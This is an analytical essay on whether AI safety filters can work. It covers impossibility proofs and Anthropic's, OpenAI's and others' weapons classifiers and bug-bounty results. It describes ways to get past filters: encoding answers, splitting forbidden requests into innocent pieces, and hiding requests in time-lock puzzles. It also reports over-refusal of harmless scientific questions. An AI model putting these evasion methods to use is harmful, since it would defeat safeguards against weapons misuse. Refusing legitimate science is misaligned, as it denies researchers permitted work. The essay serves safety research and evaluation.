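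A computer can enforce a syntactic rule perfectly, as the filter for ten-token sequences did, but the rule may not cover what the provider cares about. A well-worded semantic rule does cover it, but is difficult to enforce.

The paper's first argument concerns computer programs. Language models write a lot of code, and a provider might want to block programs that cause harm when run. According to Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

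Suppose a provider wants to block programs that print "Happy birthday". A user asks for a program that runs a long calculation and prints the greeting if the calculation ever finishes. To classify this program correctly, the filter has to determine whether the calculation will finish, and no method can do that for every calculation.

The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. It assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A provider could block every program it cannot verify as harmless, and would then never miss a harmful one, but it would also block a great many harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues also make the more practical point that, after decades of work, malicious software is still difficult to detect when its programmer is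 trying to avoid detection.

### The proof that a filter must permit everything or nothing

The paper's second argument applies to texts of limited length, so it does not depend on unlimited memory. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes and answer in that code. It also assumes that if the provider forbids a text, it must forbid an encoded version of that text for anyone who can decode it. The second assumption seems reasonable. If someone replaces each letter of a cake recipe with the next letter of the alphabet, "flour" becomes "gmpvs", but a reader who knows the code can still follow the recipe.

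Suppose, then, that a provider forbids cake recipes and permits weather forecasts.

1. Take one forbidden text and one permitted text, say a recipe for sponge cake and a forecast of rain in Leeds.
2. There is a code that swaps these two texts and leaves all other texts alone. It is reversible, because swapping twice restores the original.
3. A user who knows this code asks for the recipe in code. By the first assumption, the model answers with the forecast.
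4. The user decodes the forecast and has the recipe. By the consistency rule, the provider must therefore forbid the forecast for this user.
5. The filter receives only the forecast and has no information about which codes the user knows. To be sure of following the rule, it has to block the forecast for everyone. But the provider permits the forecast, which is a contradiction.

The same steps work for any pair of forbidden and permitted texts, so the only filters that never break the consistency rule are the one that permits nothing and the one that permits everything. In the paper's notation, P is either ∅ (the empty set) or Σⁿ (all strings of up to n tokens).

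The proof does not depend on how the filter works. A person with perfect judgement who read every answer would fail in the same way, as would a prison officer reading inmates' letters. The filter for exact copies failed because its rule was too narrow, but even the best possible rule would fail here, because the meaning of a text depends partly on what its reader knows.

The weak point is the code in step 2, because anyone who can write a rule that turns that particular forecast into the recipe must already have the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real users would need a code that works on texts they have not seen, such as the letter-shifting one. But shifting a recipe's letters produces gibberish, and a filter could block anything it cannot read.

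A user could in principle get round that too, by hiding the recipe in the wording of readable text, but this takes a lot of text. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each character of a recipe carries about 4.75 bits of information, where a bit is a single yes or no. If each sentence of a forecast could hide one bit, a 1,000-character recipe would need a forecast of about 4,750 sentences. Compressing the recipe first would shorten the forecast, but it would still be suspiciously long.

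### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues' other main argument needs no codes at all. A user can ask for permitted pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Someone who wants a cake recipe might ask once about the proportions of flour and eggs in a batter, another time about how baking powder works, and a third time about oven temperatures. None of the answers is a recipe, so even a perfect filter would let each of them through. (The authors credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea, in a story in which several robots each carry out an innocent-looking step of a plan that harms a human.)

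The provider could also forbid the pieces, but then it would have to refuse most questions about cooking and many about chemistry. A syntactic rule does not help either, because each piece can satisfy it.

This argument is limited because the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, no useful service can forbid the letters that make up every text, but letters help only a user who already knows what order to put them in. How much a user gains from the pieces therefore depends on how much of the whole they already understand, and Glukhov and colleagues say that this has to be assessed case by case. For images, the gain is probably small. A user who wants a picture of Mario could ask for a red cap, a moustache and a pair of blue overalls and combine them in an image editor, but it would be quicker to find an existing picture.

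### Filters with less computing power than the model

The all-or-nothing proof requires the user and the model to share a code that the filter does not have. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. In their main result, anyone with enough computing time could read the hidden message, but the filter does not have enough.

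Filters usually have less computing power than the models they guard, because providers want them to be fast and cheap. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026, final version) gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard 4, a filter model with about 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of work. The original version, from 1996, starts with two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and their product n. The solution is

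r^(2^t) mod n

where r is a random number, "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and t sets the difficulty. Someone who knows only r and n has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times, taking the remainder each time. Someone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first calculating a smaller exponent:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then r^e mod n, which gives the same answer. With toy values of p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The shortcut gives e = 1,024 mod 60 = 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the person who made the puzzle can still solve it quickly, while everyone else has to wait.

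In Ball and colleagues' construction, a program seals a forbidden request inside such a puzzle. It then hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt, using the puzzle's digits to make the wording choices that a language model would normally make at random. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The model has more time, so it recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

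The researchers proved several versions of this result. Some apply to filters whose computing time grows reasonably slowly with the length of the text ("polynomial time"), even if the filters use more time than the model.

| What the filter checks | Computing time allowed to the filter | Cryptographic assumption | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist | Nothing secret |
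| Prompt | Any polynomial time | One-way functions exist | A secret key shared with the model |
| Prompt | Any polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists | The model's public key, which the filter also has |
| Prompt and answer | Any polynomial time, even more than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist | Enough time to solve the puzzle |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The 2026 version also uses one-way functions in the first result to make the puzzle look random. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, although Ball and colleagues describe them as standard in cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle, but researchers have since designed puzzles that may resist such a computer.

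The model is the least realistic part of the proof. Ball and colleagues showed that a weak filter fails for at least one model, and in 2025 they conceded that the model they constructed may behave in a "contrived" way. No company would deliberately build a chatbot that looks for puzzles in its prompts and obeys whatever it finds inside them. The researchers reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody used them to steal money. They add that an outside body may have to filter a model without access to its internals, and would then need a filter that works for any model.

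The second reply is stronger, and it suggests the theorem matters more for a regulator than for a provider. A company that filters its own model has trained that model and can test it for strange behaviour. But it still faces milder versions of the same problem. No cryptography was involved when Sora 2's filter failed to recognise "crossing aminal", which another part of the system recognised.

In 2025, Ball and colleagues argued that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, so an external filter cannot make an untrusted model safe. In 2026 they added that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. These conclusions go further than their proof, which rules out only a low-compute filter that is guaranteed to work on every possible model. The proof leaves open how well such a filter works on a particular model. It also does not show that judgement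 inside the model would do better, and Ball and colleagues describe a later attack, inspired by the proof, that got past the trained refusals of several commercial chatbots.

### If the filter also checks the prompt

The all-or-nothing proof concerns a filter that receives only the model's answer. In step 3, the user had to describe the code to the model somehow. If they did so in the prompt, a filter that also checks the prompt can use that description to decode the answer. It can also refuse all requests for encoded answers, though this would annoy some programmers and puzzle-setters. Exchange classifiers have this advantage because they judge an output together with its prompt.

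Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict impossibility result does not apply to filters of this kind. They add that a provider who knew how to build one would also know how to filter prompts properly, and so would not need it. That seems doubtful, because a filter that has both the prompt and the answer can use the prompt to interpret the answer, which is easier than predicting the answer from the prompt alone.

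The other arguments still hold to varying degrees. Rice's theorem still applies to programs. Harmful information requested in separate pieces still gets through, because each question and answer is innocent on its own. Ball and colleagues' theorem about outputs also holds, since it assumes the filter has both the prompt and the answer. But it concerns answers whose harm becomes apparent only later, after more computation than the filter can do. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

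Most pictures of characters are an easy case for a filter. A picture of Mario is a problem for Nintendo only if people can recognise him, and a good enough classifier should be able to recognise him too. The image filters in the earlier tests therefore failed mainly because they used weak classifiers and checked mostly the prompt, rather than because of the limits these theorems describe.

The proof also assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models often made arithmetic errors and that GPT-4 would struggle with the most elaborate version of their argument. Chatbots can now write and run programs, which makes the assumption much more realistic for text. It is still unrealistic for an image generator working on its own, which cannot reliably scramble a picture so that the user can restore it exactly. Even with text, getting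 past a filter can make the model's answers worse.

### Impossible in principle, costly in practice

A filter is complete, in the sense of these theorems, if it never misses anything, whoever the user is and however hard they try. A filter that misses one attempt in a million is therefore incomplete, and so is one that misses half. The theorems do not cover how long a user would need to get past a filter, or how many people would have the skill.

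Glukhov and colleagues prove that even a service that can give only two different answers could leak any text the model can produce, one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character recipe would take 8,000 separate answers, all of which would have to be correct. The filter on such a service is incomplete, but almost anyone who wanted a recipe would get it from another source.

In experiments with books, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to start reproducing Harry Potter and 5,179 for GPT-4.1, which then refused to continue past the first chapter. When they put more work into GPT-4.1, they recovered more text from other books and chapters. Both models' safeguards were incomplete, but in these runs GPT-4.1 took about twenty times as many attempts and produced much less of the book.

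The near-complete copy from Claude cost about $120, far more than the paperback. Ahmed and colleagues quote a remark from earlier research that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". A filter can deter piracy without being complete if it makes the chatbot a worse source than the alternatives. Gemini's safeguards barely did so, since three-quarters of the novel cost only $2.44.

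Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues moved some way towards this view in *Position* (2024), the peer-reviewed version of their paper. They concede that they studied worst cases. Users may not be able to find the programs that a filter cannot classify, so the demand for a filter that can verify everything may be "overly conservative". They are more concerned about coded answers and answers given in separate pieces, which they think users could exploit reliably. They also observe that people who work on AI safety have not made clear whether they want guarantees or would settle for good results in tests.

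That is probably the main disagreement. The theorems are close to decisive for someone who wants a guarantee, because the argument about separate pieces applies to any service that answers a wide range of questions. But they can't measure how much effort it takes to get around a filter, which someone needs to know to judge whether the filter is worth having.

### Access control and monitoring

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat filtering as a computer security problem and stop expecting a better classifier to solve it. Security engineers often look after systems they cannot make perfectly safe, so they rely on access control, which limits who can use what, and on monitoring what users do.

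Access control avoids some of the difficulty of judging what a text means, because it depends on where the text came from and who is asking. In the paper's proposed framework, every user, model, tool and data source has a security level. A tool such as an email program carries out instructions only from sources at its own level or above, so a malicious message from a stranger cannot make it send anything, however cleverly the message is worded.

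This framework still uses filters where information has to pass between levels. For these points, Glukhov and colleagues propose a very strict syntactic rule that lets the model return only texts from an approved list of templates, with blanks for details such as names and dates. The provider can check every template in advance. Such a list could be enough for an assistant that schedules meetings but not for a general chatbot, and they accept that the rule would exclude many harmless answers.

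The framework suits tools and private data better than it suits knowledge inside the model. A company can require permission to access its customer database, but everyone who prompts the same chatbot uses the same trained model, with everything it has learned. To control access to that knowledge, the provider would have to identify users and give them different models or filters.

Monitoring an account's history is a more natural way to catch a prohibited request split into separate questions, because the history can show what the questions add up to. But as Glukhov and colleagues point out, the user can spread the questions over several accounts or put some of them to another company's model, so no single provider has the whole list.

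## How well do classifiers built against weapons misuse hold?

The theorems don't show how much work it takes to get past a good but incomplete filter. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has built classifiers to stop its Claude chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has offered outsiders thousands of dollars to get past them.

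The classifiers slow attackers down greatly. Attackers who beat them typically reported spending tens of hours, whereas expert government testers have broken some chatbots with weaker safeguards in about ten minutes. But the same testers have got past the safeguards of every system they have tried, and the evidence that Anthropic's newer classifiers are better than its older ones comes from a handful of cases.

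### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The permitted categories are essential because they keep the classifier from refusing too many harmless questions.

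A language model without safety training then writes questions that cover the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rewords these examples to produce more, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers also include harmless material from contractors to reduce false positives. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples, which is much faster than collecting them by hand.

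The 2025 system used this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers, one for prompts and one for outputs. After each token Claude writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold.

The service can't restore an answer once it has cut it off, so by the end of training the score at token t was the highest estimate so far:

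score(t) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Suppose the estimates for four successive tokens are 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 and 0.10, and the threshold is 0.50. The answer stops at the third token, even though the fourth estimate is below the threshold. Training on the maximum therefore teaches the classifier to avoid a high estimate unless it has good evidence.

### The 2025 bug bounty

Anthropic tested an early version through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain.

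Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps. Someone without training would need detailed help with nearly all of them and couldn't check whether the answers were right, so a jailbreak that works on one question would be much less useful to them than one that works every time.

A language model graded the answers against checklists that the researchers had built from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer.

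The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported time, so it may be too high. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions at half the unguarded model's detail, although nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five questions in full detail. Combining all of one person's reports raised that maximum to six.

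The researchers thought that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading, and that many answers were therefore less useful than their scores implied. The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's six out of ten to illustrate how far partial success might get an attacker. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all N steps is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. Assuming independence favours the defence, though, because an attack that works on one step will often work on the next.

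The prototype's main drawback was refusing about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for a commercial chatbot. The researchers therefore built a more permissive system that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests with attacks that were not in its training data, the new system blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for Claude's own trained refusals.

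Bounty hunters never tested this second system. The paper's abstract reports both the thousands of hours of red-teaming and the 0.38%, but the two figures describe different systems. When the researchers applied the improved method to the rules that the bounty had tested, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

They also ran a sample of the bounty hunters' prompts through different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the prompt classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Most of the prompts failed even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had changed the questions so much to get them through. The classifiers still clearly stopped far more attacks than the model's training did.

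### Judging the answer together with the prompt

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described new weaknesses in this design and a replacement for it. One weakness was that the output classifier did not receive the prompt, which it sometimes needed to recognise a harmful answer.

The replacement was an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then scores the answer a few tokens at a time, with the whole conversation as context. The researchers didn't need a special training method, because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on complete exchanges. But the new classifier took about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model had to process every answer.

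A two-stage cascade reduced the compute required. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each leads only to a second check. In this version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it ran on every exchange, so it accounted for about 77% of the total.

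The obvious next step was to make the first stage nearly free. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The model needs these numbers to write its answer anyway. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations for the current token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high z means the exchange is probably harmful. For a mid-sized open model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

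A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so in training the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so if a harmful answer opens with two harmless paragraphs, ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those paragraphs as harmless. The researchers therefore weighted each position by exp(z̄), where z̄ is the averaged score, so that positions where the probe strongly predicts harm count most and a harmless opening hardly counts.

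On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so a combination did better than either alone. In the final system, the probe monitors everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

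The researchers tested each version with a new bug bounty, this time with eight questions and a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative cost | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
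|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe (final) | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Nobody found such an attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

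### How much better is the final system?

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, so it can run on every conversation.

On a like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design to 0.05% with the final system. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a more than sevenfold improvement in false positives, but the 0.38% came from a different system with different thresholds.

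The evidence on robustness is thinner still. Suppose that the exchange classifier was exactly as easy to break as the older pair. It received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems, or about 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that no more than two did is

P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245^k × 0.755^(15 − k), for k = 0, 1 and 2

which comes to about 0.25. A gap this large would therefore arise by chance about one time in four. The same calculation for the final system's single vulnerability gives about 15%.

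The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If nothing had improved, the probability of so few would be about 4.5%. That is reasonable evidence that judging the whole exchange works better. It is probably a little weaker than the 4.5% implies, because the calculation treats attacks as independent, and someone who finds one may find several related ones.

The absence of a universal jailbreak against the final system is also weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The oldest system had four in 695,000 queries. At that rate, the final system's 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 on average, with about a 32% chance of none.

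The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier, so some of the difference could come from the models' own refusals. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because in the 2025 results the classifiers provided most of the protection. The final system's attackers had sample questions and grading criteria to practise with, and larger rewards for universal attacks, but they still found only one high-risk vulnerability.

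No bounty hunter found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the 2026 paper, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty tests a system only against those who take part, who may not include the most capable attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result for the final system, so it may be stronger than the cascade, or the experts may have spent less time on it.

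### What does a flag rate of 0.05% mean?

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to the start of January 2026. The system ran in the background and recorded what it would have blocked. Per 100 million exchanges, this rate gives

100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000 stopped exchanges

The older design, with a rate of 0.073%, would have stopped 73,000 exchanges, and a design with a rate of 0.38% would have stopped 380,000. The probe would also send about 5.5 million exchanges to the second stage, which would let nearly all of them through.

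A flag rate includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and nobody has published the split. But serious attempts to build a weapon are surely very rare. If they made up one exchange in a million, the 100 million would include 100. Even if the system caught all 100, it would also stop 49,900 other exchanges, or 499 for each real attempt.

False flags hardly matter to most users, because someone who asks about recipes and spreadsheets may never trigger the classifier. They mainly affect scientists. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of exchanges concern biology or chemistry and that all the flags fall among them. The system would then stop 5% of those exchanges, and a biochemist who asked Claude 20 questions a day would be stopped about once a day. The 1% is an invented figure, but false flags do concentrate in scientific requests. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more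 often than the separate classifier did, and in 2025 Sharma and colleagues also found that false positives were more noticeable for chemistry questions.

### Getting past the classifier can make the answers worse

An attack can get the model to answer, but the answer may be bad. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on the older classifiers. They tried each on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude's score fell from its usual 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

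GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Measured from there, the first attack destroyed about 85% of Claude's advantage over guessing, and the second destroyed about half:

(32.3 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 0.15

(49 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 0.49

This loss adds protection that success rates don't measure, especially against beginners, who can't tell which answers are wrong. A beginner who follows ten steps, half of them unreliable, will probably fail somewhere.

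It would be unwise to depend on this loss of ability, however, because attackers can choose whichever attack does the least damage. The researchers found the gap between the two results worrying for this reason, and they expect that people can develop attacks that preserve more of the model's ability. The loss may also matter less as models improve, since a very capable model can get worse and still be good enough to help an attacker.

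### How long do experts need?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own specialists attack models from many companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) said the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

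Seven hours is a great improvement, but it is still only one working day. It is also far less than the 1,736 hours that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme spent on its final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the bounty total combines everyone's time, including that of people who made no progress, whereas the Institute's testers attack models professionally. The systems and the standards of success probably differed too. Still, a skilled team may work many times faster than an average participant, which would make the bounty figures less reassuring.

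A strong classifier for one subject also doesn't make the rest of a model harder to jailbreak. On one model, the Institute's testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories, Davies said.

Models also do not become much safer simply by becoming more capable. Davies reported that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributed the progress to effort and investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, so companies willing to spend the money can make their models more robust.

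In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation makes expert hours a less reliable measure of robustness, because an attack that takes a specialist weeks to develop may take the next person very little time to run.

### The safeguards on Anthropic's 2026 models

The models that classifiers guard have become more dangerous since these studies. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The company sells a version of the same model to the public as Fable 5, guarded by classifiers.

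Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers strict at launch. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead, so a false positive somewhat lowered the quality of the answer but didn't always end in a refusal. The 5% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and these classifiers covered more than biology and chemistry. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains that they also covered cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. Even so, users were evidently going to encounter these safeguards much more often.

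Strict settings did not prevent a serious jailbreak of Fable 5, and the technique led the US government to impose export controls. When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is a strong result against a known attack, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block an unknown one. Even a success rate below 1% may be enough for someone who keeps trying, unless Anthropic closes the account first.

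Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut this large suggests that most of the original blocks stopped work that Anthropic was willing to allow.

In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and that there was no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards. It also acknowledged that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, released in November, kept strong safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity.

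### OpenAI, Google and the weakest model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a fast first stage checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether to block the answer. The first stage includes classifiers that work on the model's activations, much like Anthropic's probes. For higher-risk uses, these classifiers can also pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

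OpenAI tested Astra's trained refusals without the monitoring and reported a safety score of 0.998 on the most severe biology prompts, up from 0.943 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an outside test, however, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best models refuse more than 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

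Part of the difference probably comes from disagreement about what a model should refuse. SecureBio drew up its own list of forbidden requests, and OpenAI may mean to allow some of them. SecureBio also pointed out that the answers a model gives can vary a lot in how dangerous they are. The improvement made wrongful refusals nearly five times as common, as the share of harmless requests that received an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%.

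OpenAI also attacked its own safeguards with automated red-teaming, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of A100-class chip time. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and added protections against them. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. The companies' testers had more feedback about what the safeguards were blocking than an ordinary user would, so their failure is stronger evidence for the safeguards.

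Even so, OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested the models in July under identical conditions and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could both be jailbroken for less.

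The costs of breaking the models differed by a factor of more than a hundred, which implies that the weakest model cost less than about $140 to break. An attacker who doesn't mind which chatbot they use can start with that one.

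## Does failure on cartoon characters predict failure on weapons information?

The prompt "video game plumber" got past ChatGPT's block on Mario at once, while people who beat Anthropic's weapons classifiers typically needed tens of hours. But a weapons request that gets through could lead to many deaths, whereas an image of Mario does Nintendo very little harm. The record of image filters seems to be a fair guide to whether a weapons classifier will ever fail, but it is a poor guide to how often the classifier will fail or how much harm will follow.

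### Why the failure might carry over

Both kinds of filter leave the model's ability intact. Anthropic still uses one underlying model for Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, so any biology knowledge in Mythos is also in Fable, just as an image generator that blocks requests for Mario still has the ability to draw him.

Both also face users who adapt and share what works. People who plan to make a weapon have good reason to keep quiet, but hobbyists publish jailbreaks for fun, and anyone can read them.

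A more capable model also understands more indirect requests, and in biology an indirect request can look normal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also involve dangerous material. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

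Weapons information is harder to filter than cartoon characters in one respect. A filter can check whether a finished picture shows Mario, but an answer about growing a virus may be word for word the same for a vaccine developer and for someone planning an attack. Even a perfect classifier could not tell from the text which of them it was for, because they differ only in how they intend to use it.

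One success may also be enough to cause a catastrophic harm. A 1% failure rate would make a cartoon filter the best on the market, but if each of a hundred serious attackers had an independent 1% chance of getting what they need, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%.

### An answer is not yet a weapon

A user who gets a recognisable picture of Mario has what they wanted and can check it at a glance. A chatbot's answer about a weapon is only a set of instructions, which must be long, correct and specific to work. Somebody still has to carry them out with real materials, and a beginner can't tell which parts are wrong.

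Red-teaming results for weapons classifiers cover only the first part of this process. Cunningham and colleagues graded answers by how detailed they were, but a detailed procedure can still fail when the person who asked for it tries it.

A simple formula separates the stages:

additional successes = A × b × u

Here A is the number of people who seriously try, b is the share who get past the filter, and u is how much the answers raise each person's chance of finishing. Filter tests measure b. For Mario, u is almost 1, because anyone who gets past the filter has the picture.

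Suppose 1,000 people want a picture of Mario and 16% get past the filter, producing 160 pictures. Now suppose 100 people want a biological weapon, the same 16% get past the filter, and the answers raise each successful person's chance of finishing a weapon by one percentage point. The expected number of additional weapons is 100 × 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.16, or about a 15% chance of at least one. These numbers are invented, but they show why both sides of the argument have a point. With the same filter failure rate, the expected number of additional weapons is a thousandth of the number of pictures, but that result would still be intolerable.

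Evasion can lower u further, since some attacks have removed half or more of Claude's advantage over guessing on science questions. Handing blocked requests to a weaker model may also lower u. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model, so those attackers beat the safeguards without getting the best model's help.

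### What 153 beginners managed in a laboratory

The best public evidence on u is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

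The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what a beginner would gain from a jailbreak that always worked and did not make the model less capable.

Any such gain was small. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most notably growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though even that difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the chatbot group succeeded, so the chatbots did seem to help people get started and make progress.

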